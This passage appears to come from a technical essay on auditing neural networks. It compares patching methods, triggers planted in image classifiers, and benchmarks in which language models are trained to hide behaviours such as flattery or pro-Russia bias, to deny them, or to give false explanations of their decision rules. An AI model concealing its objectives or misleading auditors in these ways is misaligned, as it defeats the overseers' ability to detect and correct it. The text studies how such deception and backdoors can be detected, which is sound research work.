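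Testing on new examples can expose a direction that fits only its training examples, but it doesn't remove an overshoot that comes from the model's geometry, which carries over to new examples. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to search two versions of a model for the digit carried between columns in arithmetic. The learned patches produced the expected answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. In the task with two names, however, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS still exceeded the whole-state effect on sentences with unfamiliar templates in all 13 models they compared.

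### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the whole-state effect at the same place.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching there, either alone or in combination with one other part of the input, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the model.
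3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect, don't use the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen, to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per pair of test inputs and no further training.

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't establish that the direction is the right one. In the network with three hidden numbers, patching along the misleading direction has the same effect as copying the whole state, a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a direction is spurious either. Patching along Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than copying the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), but further tests linked the direction to the components that write and use the name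 order.

The reference can also be too low. Tanyel and Ayvaz copy the state at the last token of each part of a sentence and combine at most two parts, so they may miss information spread over three. Whole-state patching may also show little effect if the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. It copies everything that differs between two inputs, so an auditor can attribute the effect to a feature only if the inputs differ in that feature alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patches between pairs of inputs, so their numbers don't apply directly to steering vectors added at an arbitrary strength.

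### The same selection as in an adversarial search

PGD and DAS both use gradients to select a change for its effect on the output. PGD can move an input in any direction up to a fixed size, whereas DAS can move a state only as far as two natural states differ along the chosen direction. This limit does not guarantee that the effect DAS finds reflects what the model does on natural inputs, because a direction can get its natural variation from one feature and its influence on the output from another.

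The heron classifier from earlier computes 2p + 50q. Suppose p and q are activations inside the network, and an egret with p = −1 and a heron with p = 1 have the same q. Copying both activations from the heron to the egret raises the score by 4, all from the change in p, which represents plumage. Copying only the component along the direction with the largest effect, about (0.72, 0.69), raises the score by 52. Most of that increase comes from moving q by 1.0, a thousand times the largest value q reaches in real photographs.

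An attacker would change q directly. DAS has to include some of p in its direction because the two birds differ only in p, but nearly all the effect still comes from q. As in an attack, the size of the effect measures only the classifier's sensitivity. An auditor who ranked directions by effect would put this one far above plumage, even though the classifier relies almost entirely on plumage.

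## Tests with planted features, and the checks they support

We know this ranking is wrong because we wrote the heron classifier's formula. Nobody has such a formula for a network trained on photographs, so an auditor whose visualization shows a feather has no known answer to check it against. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a feature. They train a network to give a chosen output whenever a chosen pattern appears, confirm that it does so on new inputs, and ask people or AI agents who don't know the pattern to find it.

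### Triggers planted in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by fine-tuning it on altered training data. They pasted patches into some photographs, redrew others in a new style, and relabelled others that already contained a certain object. Each patch or style appeared in about one photograph in 3,000, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 points.

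| Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style covering the whole picture | The style of a jaguar image makes it answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| An object in the scene | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each trigger, nine tools generated images meant to show what causes the wrong answer. A separate group of 100 people for each tool saw its ten best images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that people using the best tool picked the right trigger 49% of the time. Showing people the images from all nine tools together worked slightly better than any single tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

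Two of the best tools were adversarial attacks in which an image generator draws the patch, so that it tends to resemble an object. Another found natural images that activate the network similarly to such patches, pasted them into photographs and kept the ones that fooled it. Gradient ascent can therefore lead people to a feature that the network really uses. Ordinary feature visualization that maximized the wrong answer's score worked fairly well when a small auxiliary network drew the image, but failed when the tool built the image from waves. Visualizing units inside the network helped less than visualizing the wrong answer.

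Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. Their task was easier because they received images that already contained the trigger patch. Most still did little or no better than a simple edge detector at marking it.

No tool helped people find the style triggers, although these changed the network's answer at least 82% of the time. The object triggers were much weaker, but people could find some of them. A strong effect on the model evidently doesn't make a feature easy to find or recognize.

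The 2024 competition used the same network and added four secret object triggers. Two of the five entries identified all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and one of the two also set a new record on the original 12. The entries still could not identify the style triggers. Both successful methods can compare the altered network with an ordinary one to find concepts or confusions that only the altered network shows, but most auditors have no clean copy to compare with.

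### Debugging without an answer key

Engineers normally work without planted features. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, used features from an adversarially trained network to describe the images that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies. They measured each feature in every photograph and looked for values at which errors were common. The standard network misclassified 30.9% of purses overall, but 41.8% of those where a feature that seems to detect buckles was weak.

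They then showed 14 machine-learning practitioners similar results, this time about the robust network's own errors. All 14 could describe the features in at least one of the two groups of images they inspected, and ten could in both. Several spotted likely shortcuts, such as a "seat belt" class that seemed to depend on hair.

This is good evidence that people can understand robust features and think of repairs. But nobody knew the right answers, so we can't tell from the study how often the practitioners were correct. The buckle result is also only an association, since purses without buckles may be harder to recognize for some other reason. Singla and colleagues note that features taken from a robust model may describe the data without being part of the inspected model. An engineer could test the buckle by removing it from photographs of purses and counting how many of the model's answers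 change.

### Hidden traits in language models

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human teams can do such an exercise only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a repeatable version with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent talked to a model, used one extra tool and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

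| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviours found |
|---|---|
| A second model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model writes many openings for its replies | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

Plain chat with no extra tool beat the honesty vector, and well-organized prompting beat every tool that used the model's activations. The honesty vector often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

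Other internal tools helped only on some models. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker of two methods of training the model not to confess. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the success rate by three or four points. In one favourable case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). With organized prompting, the agent found the bias in 15 runs.

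If a model openly describes its own behaviour, an internal tool can add little. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some received no training in explanation. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict others.

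| Information given to the agent | No explanation training | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| With relevance patching, a gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Gradients were the only internal information that reliably helped. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the importance score each tool gave a fact. Whether the fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but no more than about 2% for sparse autoencoders or the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words. The logit lens's scores depended mainly on which fact it was scoring. It could detect that the model represented a car's colour, but not whether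 colour affected the decision.

This success for gradients is compatible with their failure to separate the digit from the meaningless square in Shah and colleagues' images. Zhong and colleagues scored ten named facts, each with an ordinary value, and the models had learned to ignore most of them. By contrast, a gradient over thousands of pixels can point towards combinations that no natural image contains.

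### Whether planted features resemble learned ones

Planting can leave traces that ordinary learning does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned language models with the originals on the first few words of unrelated web text. The average difference in activations often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, in a model trained on false facts about cakes, it pointed to baking words. An agent with this information identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace.

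The training method used to plant a behaviour also affects how well internal tools work, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless habits in small models, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often across methods, but the tools' success still varied widely. The most realistic method, which worked the habit into the model's original preference training, often produced the models that were hardest for the tools to read. Models that learned the habit by imitating another model that had it were usually even harder to read.

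Realism does not always make a feature harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. A crude planting method can therefore make a tool look better than it is by leaving an obvious trace, or make it look worse than it is by damaging the model.

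A more direct test uses behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

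They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted traits. A planted trait often shows up as a concept that is absent from the prompt, such as cakes in a text about something else. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so the agent needs to know which of many visible concepts matters. One tool's descriptions linked the relevant concept to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it. The test excluded steering and patching because they come close to running the experiment that the agent has to predict, so the results are not evidence against those methods.

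Image triggers may be less artificial. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that a tennis ball acts as a trigger for networks trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs, and argues that we can't distinguish planted triggers from natural features without strong assumptions about the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) finds natural counterparts for most kinds of planted trigger. But networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, and people can name nearly all the planted features described here. A tool's failure to find these features is therefore more informative than its success, unless the planting damaged the model.

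### Five checks on a candidate feature

Benchmarks mostly count how many planted features a tool finds, but an auditor also has to worry about false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026) measured both in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical facts, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk for one group. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

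However, 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check failed the check. Most of the problems that failed were real but small, while 15% of all checked reports described something that wasn't in the model. The AI also listed 601 unexpected relationships in models without planted flaws. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. A relationship can be present in a model without being true of patients, so an auditor needs separate evidence for each claim.

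The table gives five checks that an auditor can run without an answer key.

| Check | What the auditor does | Question it helps to answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation on natural inputs | Measures the feature in unaltered inputs and compares its range with the size of the edit that changed the answer | With correct labels, is it predictive in the data? Without them, could it matter to this model? | A feature may vary without affecting the model, and a rare trigger may be missing from the sample |
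| Removal on natural inputs | Sets the feature to its average, or to its value in another input, and counts changed answers | Does this model use it? | The edit may damage something else, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere |
| Retraining from new seeds | Trains fresh networks on the same data and repeats the removal | Do other models learn it? | The networks share data and architecture, and a quirk of one network can still decide its answers |
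| Matched random control | Repeats the removal with random patterns of similar size, fineness and natural variation | None alone, but it shows whether the removal effect is specific | A poorly matched control, or only one, can make any feature look special |
| Prediction on held-out cases | Writes down which new inputs will change their answer, then tests them | Does this model use it? Do people understand it well enough to predict its effects? | Some answers are easy to predict without the feature, and new cases from the same source share its quirks |

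Planted triggers show why one check is rarely enough. A trigger that occurs in one photograph in 3,000 will be missing from a random sample of 1,000 about 72% of the time, so it could easily seem not to vary. It would probably pass the retraining check, because new networks trained on the same altered photographs would also learn to associate a fork with the label "cicada". Passing would show that the link is in the data, even though it has nothing to do with cicadas.

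The most important way to check whether a model relies on a feature is to remove the feature. When the candidate is a direction in the model's activations, the auditor should compare its effect with that of patching the whole state. As Karvonen and colleagues did, the auditor should also compare predictions made using the proposed explanation on held-out cases with those of someone who hasn't seen it. Otherwise, the auditor may credit the explanation for predictions anyone could have made without it.

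### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear" and is right 90% of the time. An auditor alters 200 X-rays by gradient ascent until the label changes. Radiologists see no difference, but amplifying the changes reveals a fine texture over the lungs. The texture could be an early sign of disease, a trace of the scanner's software, or a pattern that matters only when exaggerated.

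The auditor first checks that the 200 changes have something in common, because otherwise there is no single feature to test. If they do, averaging them (with the sign reversed for changes towards "clear") gives a single texture, and the auditor can measure how strongly any X-ray contains it. The next table shows two invented sets of results, in which the first four checks use 1,000 unaltered X-rays.

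| Check | Results that support a finding | Results that indicate an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | The edits moved the texture by 2.6 times its natural standard deviation | The edits moved it by 30 times its natural standard deviation |
| Removal | Setting the texture to its average changed 84 answers | It changed 7 answers |
| Random control | Removing each of 20 matched random textures changed 5–14 answers | The same |
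| Retraining | Removal changed 61–90 answers in four of five new networks | Removal changed 4–12 answers in all five |
| Prediction | 41 of 50 answers changed as predicted, compared with 3 of 50 in the comparison group | 2 of 50 changed, compared with 3 of 50 |

In the first column, the texture changes by an amount that occurs naturally. If its strength follows a bell curve, about one in fifteen random pairs of real X-rays differs by at least as much. Removing the texture changes six times as many answers as removing the most disruptive of the 20 random control textures. If the texture were no different from the controls, it would have the largest effect only about one time in 21.

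For the prediction check, the auditor uses X-rays from a second hospital and picks 50 whose labels seem to depend on the texture. The comparison group has equally borderline scores but an average amount of texture. Without that group, the auditor might succeed just by picking borderline cases, whose labels any edit could change. The auditor should also predict label changes, not just which way the score will move, since even the faint pattern q in the heron classifier would pass that easier test.

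The auditor should report the first set of results even though nobody can say what the texture is. A fair wording would be "Setting this texture to its average changed 84 of 1,000 answers, compared with at most 14 for random textures. We don't know what causes it." The auditor could also report the effect on accuracy. If 67 of the 84 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one and 17 did the reverse, accuracy fell by five points, from 90% to 85%.

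None of this shows whether the dependence is legitimate. To find out, the auditor could examine the X-rays from each scanner separately. If the texture differs between scanners but doesn't predict pneumonia among X-rays from the same scanner, the classifier has probably learned which scanner the sickest patients go to, and may fail when the hospital replaces that scanner. If the texture still predicts pneumonia within each scanner's X-rays, it may be a sign of disease that radiologists can't see, just as they can't see what in an X-ray reveals a patient's recorded race.

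In the second column, the classifier is sensitive to the texture but hardly relies on it. The auditor should not use the texture to explain the classifier's diagnoses, but should mention it as a security weakness if someone could tamper with the X-rays. The auditor still doesn't know what the classifier does rely on, and could repeat the search with a limit based on how much each texture naturally varies.

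If removing the texture changed 84 answers in this classifier, but changed no more answers than the controls did in any retrained one, the auditor should still report the texture as a quirk of this classifier, because the hospital uses it. Training another network may remove the problem. If the retrained networks were all sensitive to the texture but removing it changed few answers in any of them, the pattern would transfer but still wouldn't explain their diagnoses.

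Before calling the texture an artifact, the auditor should confirm that the checks could have detected a real dependence. One way is to train a copy of the classifier to rely on a different faint texture that varies about as much in natural X-rays. If removing this planted texture also changes only 7 answers, the removal method is probably too weak, and the original result is little evidence that the first texture is an artifact.

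Even a sound verdict holds only for X-rays like those in the sample. A new scanner might add the same texture at 30 times its present strength, and the classifier's diagnoses would then depend on the texture even though the classifier had not changed.
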